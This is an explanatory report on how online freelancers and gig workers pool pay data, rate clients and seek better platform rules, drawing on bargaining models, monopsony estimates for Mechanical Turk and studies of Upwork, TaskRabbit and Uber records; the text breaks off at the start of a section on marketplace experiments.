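# How freelancers on online platforms use pay sharing, client ratings and petitions to gain bargaining power

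## How online freelance platforms work and what puts freelancers at a disadvantage

An online labour platform is a website that matches people and firms who want work done (clients) with freelancers who do it remotely. The platform handles the payment and sets the rules and fees for both sides. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) cites an estimate of 160 million registered workers worldwide, though far fewer find work in any given month. The workers are self-employed. They find their own clients, supply their own equipment and carry risks that an employer would otherwise bear, while the platform's algorithms shape which jobs they get (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*).

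Freelancers on online platforms usually know less than their clients and have no vote on the platform's rules. They have responded by sharing information about pay, publicly rating clients, and petitioning platforms for better rules. How much these tactics can achieve depends on how the platforms work and why freelancers are at a disadvantage.

### Kinds of platform

Project marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com sell whole pieces of work, such as a website, a logo or a translation. On Upwork and Freelancer.com, clients mostly post jobs and freelancers bid for them, while on Fiverr freelancers mostly advertise services at a stated price. In its 2024 financial year, Freelancer.com carried 1.1 million job postings and a little over $130 million in payments, and completed jobs averaged a modest $334. If those figures cover the same jobs, roughly one posting in three ended in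 payment.

Microtask sites offer jobs that take seconds or minutes, such as labelling an image or answering a short survey, and pay per task. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005 and closed in September 2026. More than 500,000 workers had signed up over the years. Kauffman (2026) relied on the site as a full-time job after an illness. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* describes a workforce that included single parents, carers and disabled people who had few other ways to earn.

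Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor hire contractors to train AI by labeling data, writing sample answers and grading model output. Mechanical Turk offered some of the same work, but its workers could choose among thousands of clients. These firms instead act as intermediaries between contractors and AI developers, assigning the tasks and setting the pay rate.

### From posting to payment on a marketplace

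A shop owner who wants a website fault repaired can post the job on Freelancer.com at a fixed price, with a budget between $30 and $250. Galdin and Silbert (2025), who had access to the company's internal database, describe the hiring process in *Making Talk Cheap*. Freelancers search the postings by skill, language and budget, and see the newest first. Those who want the job send a bid and a short written proposal. Freelancer.com then ranks the applications with a proprietary algorithm that relies mostly on each worker's reputation and past performance on the site and does not consider the bid or the proposal.

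The owner reads down the ranked list, perhaps messages a few applicants, and makes an offer to one applicant or none. The chosen freelancer has 46 hours to accept. The two may split the price into "milestones", each paid when one part of the work is complete. Payment runs through the site, which also offers to settle disputes for a fee. When the job ends, the site prompts both sides to rate each other.

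Most freelancers who apply for a job earn nothing from it. In the coding jobs that Galdin and Silbert studied, the average posting drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 63 after it. The average winning bid in the later period was $108. Even the lowest bidder won only 16 per cent of the jobs that clients awarded in that period.

Hourly contracts give the freelancer more protection. On the marketplace that Stanton and Thomas studied, the client monitors the work through the platform's software, and the platform guarantees payment for the hours billed, regardless of the client's reputation. The platform kept 10 per cent of the payments.

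### From posting to payment on Mechanical Turk

A client on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, called a "requester", wrote a task, set a reward of perhaps ten cents, and posted hundreds or thousands of copies as a batch. The client could limit the batch to workers in certain countries or to workers with a high enough approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients had accepted. A worker who qualified did a task and submitted it, and the client then reviewed it.

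Amazon let clients choose how long they had to review submitted work, and approved it automatically when that time ran out, according to its guide for clients, *Approving and rejecting work*. On approval, the worker's reward and Amazon's fee were taken from the client's account. A client who rejected the work had to send the worker a message but did not have to pay. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) write in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* that clients could keep the work and refuse payment for any reason or none, and that workers had no contractual recourse and no appeal. Only the client could reverse a rejection.

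Rejections also made it harder for workers to get future jobs. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers*, a guide for researchers who recruited on the site, warns that a rejection lowers a worker's approval rating and can shut them out of later studies. The rating can fall sharply when a client rejects a whole batch at once, which workers call a mass rejection. Suppose clients have approved 990 of a worker's 1,000 tasks, a rate of 99 per cent, and one client then rejects 100 more. The rate drops to 990 out of 1,100, or 90 per cent, and the worker loses access to tasks from clients who require 95 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, the worker needs another 1,100 approvals with no rejections, which is as many tasks as they have submitted so far.

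### Four disadvantages

Freelancers are at a disadvantage in information, ratings, rules and exit.

Clients and platforms know what a job is likely to pay per hour, but freelancers often find out only by doing it. Sherry Stanley, a Mechanical Turk worker in West Virginia, began with transcription tasks because the rewards looked large. In an account reproduced in Irani's *Turkopticon* (2025), Stanley estimates losing two or three days to them before accepting that they would not pay a decent hourly wage. Stanley did not know the tasks' effective hourly pay, which is the money received after fees divided by all the hours spent, including unpaid ones. Benson and colleagues had a research assistant do tasks for clients with good and bad reputations without knowing which was which. The promised rewards were the same on average, but effective pay was 40 per cent higher with the well-regarded clients,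 because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. Mechanical Turk offered no way to sort tasks by real wage, as the economist Suresh Naidu noted in a Good Authority interview, *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018).

Platforms also score workers more strictly than they score clients. On Mechanical Turk, every worker had an approval rate that clients could use as a filter, but Amazon built no tool for rating clients. The gap is smaller on marketplaces, where both sides leave ratings and a freelancer can look at a client's record before applying. But Freelancer.com uses a worker's record to decide how high their application appears in the client's list, while it shows jobs to workers by date. A client with a poor record who posted a minute ago therefore appears above one with a good record who posted an hour ago.

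The platform alone writes the rules that freelancers accept when they sign up. It sets its fee, decides how to rank applicants and can suspend accounts. Freelancer.com has changed its ranking algorithm over the years without publishing it. Amazon set policies "by fiat", in Irani's words, and its terms classed Mechanical Turk workers as independent contractors, to whom the US minimum wage does not apply. Amazon also controlled who could monitor the tasks on offer, and in August 2017 it banned a program that a group of economists had been using to record them while logged in as an ordinary American user.

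Freelancers find it hard to leave a platform because they can't take their reviews and work history with them. A designer with 200 good reviews on Upwork starts with none on Freelancer.com, which ranks applicants by their past work on that site. Of the 92,000 people who applied for the Freelancer.com coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's study before ChatGPT's release, 71 per cent had never won a job on the platform. A platform can therefore raise its fee or tighten its rules to some extent before established freelancers find it worthwhile to leave. Clients on the site also benefit from this reluctance.

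### The bargaining formula

Economists often describe how two parties split the gain from a deal with a simple formula:

w = o + b(A − o)

Here w is the freelancer's pay and A is the most the client would pay. The outside option, o, is what the freelancer gets if there is no deal, such as the pay from the next best job. The gain from making the deal is A − o, and the freelancer's bargaining power, b, is the share of that gain the freelancer secures, between 0 and 1. With o = 20, A = 100 and b = 0.5, pay is 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60.

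Sharing pay data mainly raises b, the freelancer's bargaining power. A freelancer who knows that clients have paid others 90 for similar work has some idea of A, the most a client would pay, and is less likely to settle for 40. The data can also raise o, what the freelancer could get elsewhere, if they lead to a client who pays more. Client ratings mainly raise o, because they steer freelancers towards better clients and make it easier to turn down a bad one. They also protect the freelancer's pay, w, since a promised 60 is worth only 48 on average if the client refuses to pay one time in five. Petitions aim to change the platform's rules, and so to raise b for everyone on the site at once. For example, a right to appeal a rejection strengthens every freelancer's position with every client. Petitions can also target the platform's fee, which the formula leaves out. A 10 per cent fee taken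 from the freelancer reduces 60 to 54.

A better outside option raises pay most for freelancers with the least power over any one client, so they benefit most from knowing where else they could work. In the example, if o rises from 20 to 40, pay rises by 10, from 60 to 70. If b is only 0.1, the same change raises pay by 18, from 28 to 46. A freelancer who cannot haggle at all gains the full 20.

Stanton and Thomas used about 170,000 hourly job postings from 2008 to 2010 to estimate how much workers and clients in an online marketplace each gained relative to their outside options. The total gain was $4.24 per hour worked, of which the worker got $1.97, or about 46 per cent, and the client got $2.27. The worker's share is high for a market in which about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs in an average month and 1,100 were hired. Stanton and Thomas give two explanations. Clients do not see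 freelancers as interchangeable, and they look at only a few of them. The average client considered 18 applicants, usually the earliest, so those 18 did not have to compete with everyone else.

The figure somewhat overstates how well freelancers do, because it counts only those who were hired. When Stanton and Thomas subtracted the value of five minutes of unpaid time for every application, their estimate of the workers' total gain over the period fell from $4.52 million to $2.05 million. The data are also old. A 2023 survey of 113 freelancers found similar markups over cost, which suggests that the split had not changed much, but the sample was small.

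### Monopsony power on Mechanical Turk

On Mechanical Turk, the client set the reward for a task and workers could only accept or skip it, so a client could lower pay until too few workers accepted. This ability to pay less without losing many workers is called monopsony power. Economists measure it by the elasticity of labour supply to a single client, e, which is the percentage change in the number of willing workers when that client changes pay by 1 per cent. Where workers can easily go elsewhere, e is very large, and a client who underpays even slightly loses nearly all of them.

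The elasticity also gives the pay that would suit the client best. Suppose each task is worth p to the client (the worker's marginal product, or what one more task adds) and that a reward of w attracts a number of workers proportional to w to the power e. The client's profit is p − w on each task, multiplied by that number. A higher reward brings in more workers but earns less on each, and the two effects balance where e(p − w) = w. Rearranged, that is

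w/p = e/(1 + e)

The worker gets 75 per cent of the product when e = 3, 50 per cent when e = 1, and about 9 per cent when e = 0.1.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimate the labour supply elasticity on Mechanical Turk at around 0.1. Their 2018 working paper of the same title describes the two methods they used. First, they recorded several hundred thousand batches of tasks between 2014 and 2017, timed how long each took to fill, and used machine learning to compare batches that were alike in everything but pay. This produced an estimate of 0.08. They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random, and the average estimate was 0.14. In one of these experiments, 1,800 workers saw the same task, a third of them at 3 cents, a third at 4 and a third at 5. The shares who accepted were 60, 59 and 62 per cent, so raising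 pay by two-thirds barely increased acceptance.

Such figures are surprising for a site where workers can switch freely between thousands of clients. Dube and colleagues think that workers' tastes differ, so some accept less for tasks they like, and that poor search tools made better tasks hard to find. About 10 per cent of clients also posted 98 or 99 per cent of the tasks, according to Naidu, one of the economists on the study. Naidu also argues that platforms tend to favour clients in their design because clients are harder to attract than workers.

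Later work also found a low elasticity. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, Dube, Manning and Naidu pooled an earlier experiment with a new one from 2022 and estimated values between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with roughly 2 to 3 for low-wage workers in Oregon.

It is much less certain that Mechanical Turk workers received 9 per cent of what they produced. Dube, Jacobs and their co-authors give "less than 20%", a looser figure than the formula produces, because their model adds together the responses of workers deciding whether to start a client's tasks and those deciding whether to continue. Both figures assume that the client uses all its available power, and nobody observed what the tasks were worth to clients.

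There is reason to think that many clients paid more than they had to. Some followed norms. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, set a minimum wage for the crowdwork it paid for, and a few universities adopted fair-pay guidelines. Others did not calculate what to pay. Rewards clustered at 5, 10, 30 and 50 cents and at a dollar, and Dube, Manning and Naidu show that such rounding cost clients little. When workers barely respond to pay, a client whose reward is 18 per cent away from the most profitable one loses only about 0.3 per cent of profit. This explains careless pricing, but careless pricing can lower pay as easily as raise it.

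The formula also assumes that workers would respond just as weakly at much lower pay. The experiments varied rewards around the going rate, and a worker who accepts a cut from 5 cents to 4 may still leave the site at 1. If clients had tried to push pay towards 9 per cent of the product, the elasticity would probably have risen as pay fell, and clients would have stopped sooner. Dube, Jacobs and their co-authors still lean towards the view that clients did use their power, and Naidu said as much in the 2018 interview.

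## How freelancers collect and share pay data

Each freelancer sees little beyond the pay for their own jobs, so finding out the going rate means combining many people's records. Someone has to record the pay and time for each job, work out an hourly rate, pool it with other people's, check the entries and publish the result. Mistakes can happen at any step, and the methods differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to the freelancer.

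### From a project to an hourly figure

Suppose a designer completes a $200 project on a marketplace. The platform keeps 10 per cent, or $20, and the designer has spent $6 on bids, because some marketplaces charge freelancers to apply. The design took 10 hours. Finding the job, writing the proposal and answering the client's questions took another three, and nobody paid for those. Effective hourly pay is

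(200 − 20 − 6) / (10 + 3) = 174 / 13 = $13.38

A designer who divides the price by the hours spent designing gets $20 an hour. Fees and bidding costs lower that by $2.60, and counting unpaid hours lowers it by another $4.02, to $13.38. A designer who keeps every receipt but doesn't record unpaid time therefore misses the larger reduction.

Pay calculations should also include failed bids. A designer who applies for ten jobs and wins one has to cover the time and money spent on the other nine from that one job's pay. This expense is unlikely to be small on Freelancer.com, where the average coding job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT's release. Totalling pay and expenses over several months therefore gives a fairer figure than looking at any single project.

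Some costs arise only after the platform has paid. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who do online tasks such as labelling and checking data for AI systems. One worker described a platform that held earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, which released them to a card at the start of the next month. The card cost 120 Egyptian pounds to set up, about 4 per cent of what the average respondent earned in a month, plus a fee every three months. Exchange rates also changed during the wait. An hourly figure in dollars, taken from the platform's payment page, would not reflect these fees, delays or exchange-rate changes.

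### Pooling, checking and publishing

Two freelancers' pay figures are comparable only if both counted the same things. One designer may report $20 an hour and another $13.38 for identical jobs because the first counted only the design hours. A useful entry therefore includes the type of work, the date, the fees deducted and which hours were counted, and usually the freelancer's country and experience.

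False or careless entries do less damage if the organiser reports the median (the middle value) instead of the mean. Suppose nine designers report hourly pay of $10, 11, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15 and 16, and a tenth enters $90 as a joke. The mean jumps from about $13 to almost $21, while the median moves from $13 to $13.50. But the median doesn't protect against a group of people entering false figures together, or against an unrepresentative set of contributors. If mostly dissatisfied freelancers fill in the form, the median will mainly reflect their pay, which may differ from that of freelancers overall.

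Detailed categories make pay data more useful but harder to publish safely. If an organiser splits 500 entries by ten types of work, five countries and two levels of experience, the 100 resulting groups average five entries each. In a group that small, a client may recognise their own project and guess who reported it. Organisers usually leave out client names and withhold results for groups below a minimum size, which removes much of the detail that freelancers wanted.

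Contracts can forbid disclosure altogether. De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, interviewed 16 Upwork freelancers about "sousveillance", the monitoring of people with more power by people with less. All 16 already did some of it, mostly by looking up clients online, and one used a client company's revenue to help negotiate pay. But freelancers also described non-disclosure agreements that barred them from collecting or passing on information about a client. Two worried that they would be blamed for leaks of a client's confidential information that they had nothing to do with. Removing names from a database lowers the chance that a client will notice a breach, but the contract still applies. Competition law also limits freelancers when they agree on what to charge rather than just report what they earned.

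### Forum threads and surveys

The cheapest way to collect pay data is to ask other freelancers, either in a thread or through a form whose answers go into a shared spreadsheet. This requires no special software, and people can report work from several platforms or from clients they found elsewhere. Egyptian data workers used Facebook and WhatsApp this way, and one told Raymond and colleagues about running about 20 groups.

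Forums are useful for freelancers who need a quick answer, but their posts mix rates before and after fees, and old figures stay up without being marked as old. Groups also carry some risk. A worker in the Egyptian survey recalled that people who complained together about a rate cut "took a ban".

Surveys are more orderly but depend on memory, and the figures from the Egyptian one differ widely. Raymond and colleagues put average pay at $1.22 an hour, and the survey's average monthly earnings of $58.76 and average working week of 12.3 hours imply a similar figure of about $1.10. Yet the report also states that women earned an average of $49 over the previous three months and men $54, which implies around 30 cents an hour. Unless those last figures are really monthly, they cannot describe the same people as the others. The survey supports the conclusion that pay was very low, but its figures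 are too inconsistent to establish whether pay was above or below a dollar an hour.

### Add-ons that time the task

On Mechanical Turk, workers could use a browser add-on to time their tasks. It recorded when a worker accepted and submitted a task, divided the reward by the time between, and could send the resulting hourly rate to a shared database. Workers who later looked at that client's tasks saw this rate beside the advertised reward.

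These programs grew out of Turkopticon, which Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched in 2008, according to the project's blog post *Breaking News*. Workers used it mainly to review clients, and at first they scored each client's pay from 1 to 5. The team later switched to pay per hour because workers around the world judged pay differently, according to Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A client who paid three dollars an hour might get a 5 from a worker in one country and a 1 from a worker in another.

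TurkerView, a later service, collected hourly pay data that other developers used in their own tools. The maker of MTurk Elite, a rival add-on, advertised "Hourly wage support via Turkerview" on the Chrome Web Store's *MTurk Elite* page. When software tracks their time, workers don't have to keep notes and most memory errors are avoided, but workers have to let the program monitor them. CrowdWorkers, another add-on, needed access to a list of websites to track the time people spent on them. The Chrome Web Store's *CrowdWorkers* page shows that the list included Reddit groups and independent worker forums, where people might complain about clients.

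A handful of people kept all this running. TurkerView's program had outgrown the small script it started as, and the company announced on its blog that it had taken on Brandon Hellman, who developed the popular add-on MTurk Suite, as acting technical co-founder. But MTurk Suite was last updated in March 2023, according to its Chrome Web Store page. In October of that year a user complained there that a fault that wore out hard drives had gone unrepaired for more than a year. An add-on written for a single platform is also useful only while that platform has tasks to time.

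### Two dollars an hour on Mechanical Turk

The best-known measurement of freelance pay comes from the pooled logs of CrowdWorkers, an add-on that workers chose to install. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 workers had accepted between September 2014 and January 2017. For each task, the log recorded the reward, when the worker accepted the task, and when they submitted it or returned it unfinished for no pay. The researchers excluded the fastest and slowest 5 per cent of submitted tasks because scripts or forgotten browser tabs might explain their times.

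They then had to decide which minutes counted as work. Adding up the time from acceptance to submission or return gave a median of $1.77 an hour per worker. That understates pay for people who reserved several tasks at once and did them in turn, because it counts the time each task spent waiting as work. Counting overlapping time only once raised the median to $2.11. Including gaps of up to a minute between tasks, when the worker was probably looking for the next one, lowered it to $1.99. By any of the three methods, a typical worker made about $2 an hour, and only about 4 per cent averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

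Returned tasks were the largest source of unpaid time. They made up 13 per cent of tasks and 32 per cent of hours, about 45,800 of 144,000. Leaving out those hours would raise the group's overall hourly pay by nearly half. The log did not record why workers returned tasks, but unclear instructions and broken pages are likely reasons.

The true share is probably lower. Workers gave back half of all returned tasks within 28 seconds, but they held them for more than six minutes on average, so a few very long records must account for most of the hours. The researchers trimmed only submitted tasks, and some of the long records may come from people who accepted a task and walked away. Even if the lowest median were raised by half, it would still be less than $2.70 an hour.

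Other sources of unpaid time were smaller in the data. Short gaps between tasks came to about 4,600 hours. Clients rejected only 0.6 per cent of submitted work, but the log recorded a decision for fewer than a third of tasks. Workers may have returned doubtful tasks to avoid rejection, in which case some of the time lost to the risk of rejection is counted under returns.

The logs also showed which clients and kinds of task paid badly. The average client paid $11.58 an hour for completed tasks, far more than the average worker earned, but the clients who posted the most tasks tended to pay badly. Thousands of clients posted a single task, while one posted more than 400,000. Copying out text from images paid a median of $1.13 an hour, compared with $10.30 for judging videos. Sherry Stanley had to find out by trial which tasks paid badly, and she lost days to transcription tasks before giving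 up on them.

The sample is weaker than its size suggests. Half of the workers logged no more than about six hours, and the median worker earned $11.90 in total during the study. Someone who tried the add-on for an afternoon counts as much in the median hourly wage as someone who worked full-time for a year. The high earners' figures have the same problem, since half of the 111 workers above the minimum wage had done 12 tasks or fewer. Experienced workers may have avoided the add-on because they had little use for it. The researchers also did not know where people lived, so the share below the US minimum wage includes workers in countries where that minimum does not apply. Earlier surveys, which had different biases, put typical pay at $1 to $6 an hour, which makes a figure near $2 easier to believe.

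### Prototypes for other kinds of work

Browser add-ons could time Mechanical Turk tasks because each task had a start, an end and a fixed reward on one website. A freelance project may last weeks and spread over email, calls and design software, so newer tools rely on freelancers to enter their own figures.

In *Gig2Gether*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a web app they built for Uber drivers, pet-sitters on Rover and freelancers on Upwork. Users enter their income, expenses and hours, and see their earnings over time. They can also post short accounts of problems or good strategies, and choose whether other workers, policymakers or campaigners can read them. A further page would show how a user's earnings compare with everyone else's.

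The researchers asked 16 people (nine drivers, five pet-sitters and two freelancers) to use the app for seven days, and 14 finished. They made 120 income entries and posted 27 stories, only one of which came from a freelancer. Several liked finding out that others had the same troubles, and some hoped to use combined figures to set their rates.

The trial tested whether people could use the app and what they thought of it, but not whether it affected their pay. The comparison page held no real data during the trial, so no one could have raised a price because of it, although the developers advertise the app on the Gig2Gether website with the words "Boost Earnings". The number of entries is also weak evidence that people would contribute unprompted, because participants received $15 for each day they made an entry or posted a story.

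The trial was more informative about the obstacles. One driver dropped out for fear of breaking Uber's rules. Others did much of their work elsewhere, including one who had moved 90 per cent of it to Lyft, so records from a single platform would have badly understated their income. To keep out impostors, the researchers checked each person's platform profile over a video call, which would not be practical for thousands of users. They found no way to link the app directly to platform accounts other than commercial services, which are expensive and have doubtful privacy practices.

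A common format for work records would make it easier to combine data from several platforms. In *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work*, Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) propose one for couriers. Local delivery services would store pay, hours and distances in the same way and could release them in anonymous form. The paper illustrates the format with invented couriers and researchers, and no working network has tried it. Large platforms would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

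De Los Santos and colleagues worked at an even earlier stage. After the interviews, they showed the 16 Upwork freelancers three mock-ups: a tracker for unpaid work, a page of client reviews and a set of health reminders. Nobody used a working tool, so the study only provides evidence about attitudes. Many liked the idea of tracking their time for their own benefit rather than a client's. But one freelancer expected to "get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do", and another thought such a tool could seem condescending to people who struggled to find better-paid jobs. Freelancers also saw the record-keeping as one more unpaid chore on top of bidding for work and updating clients. For someone who earns $13.38 an hour, every ten minutes of data entry takes up working time worth about $2.20.

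### What pooled records showed about Uber

Drivers in the UK got complete records without typing them in or copying them from the app. Data-protection law in the UK and the EU gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested this data from Uber on drivers' behalf. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 drivers who volunteered their data, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

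Each driver's data arrived as 40 or more files. The researchers wrote a program to clean and join them on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, so that names and email addresses never left it. They also met 15 drivers to decide what to measure. The drivers were particularly interested in how their monthly pay had changed. They were also concerned about waiting time and Uber's share of the fare, which they could no longer see.

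From 2020 to 2024, the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour counting only the time they spent driving to pick-ups and carrying passengers, as Uber does. The average fell to £15.98 when it included time spent logged in and waiting for a job, which a UK employment tribunal had ruled was working time. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs. The gap between them is the same kind as the one between $20 and $13.38, on a much larger scale.

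The records also showed how Uber's pricing had changed. Until early 2023, the company took a fixed 25 per cent of each fare. It then introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Uber replied to criticism by saying that its average share had remained stable, and Binns and colleagues confirmed that the mean was still 25 per cent. But the median driver now gave up 29 per cent. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips. Drivers could not have found this pattern from one person's receipts or from the weekly averages that Uber later began to show in the app.

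The new pricing's effect on earnings is less clear. Average hourly pay, including waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. But the number of drivers and the demand for rides were also changing, and drivers at the workshop blamed an influx of new recruits for their longer waits. The study cannot separate these causes, as the paper acknowledges. The volunteers had already sought help with Uber data, so they may have had more complaints than most drivers. They were also younger than private-hire drivers as a whole, with 58 per cent under 40 compared with 32 per cent in official London figures.

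The researchers' evidence that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience useless for predicting pay is weaker than they suggest. They cite a statistical model trained on trips from 2022 that failed completely on trips from 2023. But in their own results, a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79 per cent of the variation in pay in 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips explained 83 per cent in 2024. Dynamic pricing alone therefore does not explain why the 2022 model failed.

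Even data straight from the company had gaps. For about a year from February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's share for that period. The files also had no number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers had to match them by time.

Freelancers on marketplaces in the UK and the EU have the same right to their data. They could use it to get a full history of their bids, contracts and fees without the automated copying that platforms prohibit, but they would still have to record their unpaid hours themselves. The method takes a lot of organisation. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or bring in lawyers before platforms responded, and it had to look after years of detailed personal records for every participant.

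## What happens to pay when rates become known

A translator who charges $15 an hour may learn from a shared spreadsheet that most people charge $25 for the same work. We would expect the translator to turn down the next $15 offer, ask for more and end up better paid.

Economists have also made the opposite prediction, based on the client's incentives. If a client pays five translators $15 an hour and agrees to raise one of them to $25, the other four will ask for $25 once they find out. The $10 raise for one translator then costs the client $50 an hour. This gives the client a strong reason to refuse the raise, and the translator who asked for it has good reason to believe the client won't give in.

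### One client and two freelancers

Suppose a client has two jobs to fill, each worth 100. One freelancer would accept 40 and the other 75. If neither knows what the other earns, the client can hire both at those prices and keep 60 + 25 = 85.

Now suppose the two freelancers tell each other their rates and neither will work for less than the other. If the client pays both 75, it keeps 25 from each job, or 50 in total. If it offers 40, only the cheaper freelancer accepts, and the client keeps 60. The client therefore offers 40 and leaves the other job undone, so the cheaper freelancer earns no more than before and the other loses the work.

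The result changes if the work is worth more. If each job is worth 120, the client keeps 90 by hiring both freelancers at 75, but only 80 by hiring just the cheaper one. The client therefore hires both, and the cheaper freelancer's pay rises from 40 to 75. This happens whenever a job is worth more than 110, because hiring the second freelancer adds 110 to what the client pays, 75 for that freelancer and 35 more for the cheaper one.

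This client already pays each freelancer the least they would accept. Freelancers on a real marketplace often get more, so a tougher client can lower their pay. Stanton and Thomas estimate that freelancers receive about 46 per cent of the gain from a hire.

### Why a client might hold out

In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) model what happens when pay becomes known and workers have some bargaining power to lose. Their 2017 draft of the same title sets out an earlier version of the model, with rules based on those of TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for errands and household jobs.

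In the 2017 version, only the client knows what the work is worth. Before hiring anyone, the client privately sets the most they will pay. Each worker then names a price. Anyone who asks for more than the limit loses the job for good, and everyone else gets the price they named. The more open pay is, the sooner workers learn what the others earn. They then ask for the highest rate they can see, and they get it.

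When workers can learn each other's rates, the client sets a lower maximum rate from the start, because everyone who stays long enough will end up earning it. Workers ask for less at first, because a high request could lose them the job and they expect to catch up later.

The size of these changes depends on k, the average share of a worker's time on the job that comes after they learn the others' pay, with earlier time counting for more. Under complete secrecy k is 0, and if everyone knows from the first day it is 1. Suppose the value of the work, A, and the worker's outside option, o, are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The client's limit, m, and the worker's opening request, r, are then

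m = (A + 50k(1 − k)) / (1 + k)

r = o/(2 − k) + 50(1 − k)

The table applies these formulas. The gains are averages over all possible values of A and o, and a pair that makes no deal counts as zero.

| | Secrecy (k = 0) | Partly open (k = 0.5) | Fully open (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's limit when the work is worth 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Pay for that work if the worker's outside option is 40 | 70 | 52, later 75 | 50 |
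| Chance of a deal | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| Worker's average gain | 8.3 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Client's average gain | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Moving from pay secrecy to full openness halves the workers' average gain and doubles the client's. The side that sets the price does better. Under secrecy, the worker in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, whereas under full openness the client does, because one rate applies to everyone. Partial openness produces the most deals, since fewer workers ask for more than the client will pay.

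The 2023 model predicts a smaller effect where workers have little individual bargaining power, because workers who already have no say over their pay have little to lose when rates become known.

In this setting, many people do the same job for one client and can ask for more pay halfway through, whereas a client on a marketplace usually hires one person for one project. But a similar problem arises when a client hires people one after another. *Screening and Information-Sharing Externalities* (2020) describes a simple case in which workers arrive in turn, unsure how much revenue they would bring in, and treat a high past wage as a sign that the firm can afford one. To protect its reputation, the firm avoids paying high wages, and wages fall as earlier deals become easier to see. A client who hires a new logo designer every month, with past rates visible, is in a similar position.

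Visible pay can also help workers hold out together for higher rates. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), workers who compete for scarce jobs under secret wages undercut one another until they earn almost nothing. If they can see wages, they can keep to a higher rate, as long as they turn down tempting offers below it. But where firms compete hard for workers, visible wages let the firms agree to hold pay down and stop poaching each other's staff. Freelance marketplaces, where dozens of people may apply for one job, look more like the first case, but it is unclear whether so many strangers could keep to a common rate.

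### Evidence from employees and errands

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested their 2023 model on US state laws that protect private-sector employees who tell colleagues what they earn. Wages fell by about 2 per cent after such laws. They fell less where employees had little individual bargaining power, for example because the employer posted a fixed rate or a union negotiated it. The laws did not require anyone to discuss pay, so the effect on employees who compared wages could be larger. Because 2 per cent is an average, some of the lowest paid may have gained.

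The 2017 draft has evidence closer to freelancing. It covers TaskRabbit jobs in 19 US cities between 2010 and 2014, when clients could either state a price or invite private bids. After adjusting for differences between workers and between jobs, bids and final pay were about 10 per cent lower when the post mentioned a price, and clients who posted a fixed price filled 12 per cent more positions. However, clients chose which kind of post to write, and those who mentioned a price may have been keener to save money in ways the data did not capture. A client announcing a price is also quite different from freelancers telling each other what they earn.

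Some jobs with several workers put them in the same room, for example to pack boxes in an office, while others sent them to different neighbourhoods to hand out catalogues. Of those who worked together, 19 per cent were paid more than they had bid, compared with 4 per cent of those who worked apart. Those who got a rise were usually paid the same as the highest bidder. Yet total pay was lower on the jobs where people worked together, by a margin similar to the 10 per cent for stated prices.

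Low bidders can earn more even as total pay falls if clients accepted only modest bids in the first place, as the model predicts. The model's other explanation, that workers ask for less because they expect their pay to catch up, fits these jobs badly because, according to the draft, bidders often did not know that a job had more than one opening.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson also ran an experiment in which they controlled how open pay was. They recruited 347 managers and 1,047 workers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk to negotiate a price per page for typing up census tables from the 1940s. Each manager had about three workers and a budget of $5 or $9 a page, and kept whatever they didn't pay the workers. Some managers negotiated with all their workers in one chat room, and others negotiated with each worker in a private one.

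Workers in the shared rooms used their colleagues' rates to negotiate. One who had asked for $1 a page pointed out that a colleague was getting $5, and the manager agreed to $5. Among managers who were free to negotiate, 88 of 104 in the shared rooms paid all their workers the same rate, compared with 21 of 82 in the private rooms.

Managers still made more profit in the shared rooms, over 50 per cent more according to the 2017 draft and 27 per cent more according to the abstract of a later version, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019). It is unclear how much of the increase came from lower pay. The draft attributes some of it to private negotiations breaking down more often, but it also reports 10 per cent less hiring in the shared rooms when managers had $9 to spend.

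### Experiments on freelance marketplaces

*How Do Employers Use Compensation History?* (Barach and Horton, 2020) reports an experiment on an online labour platform that normally showed clients the hourly rates a freelancer had earned on past jobs. For two weeks in late 2014, the platform hid those rates from a random half of the roughly 5,900 clients who posted hourly jobs.

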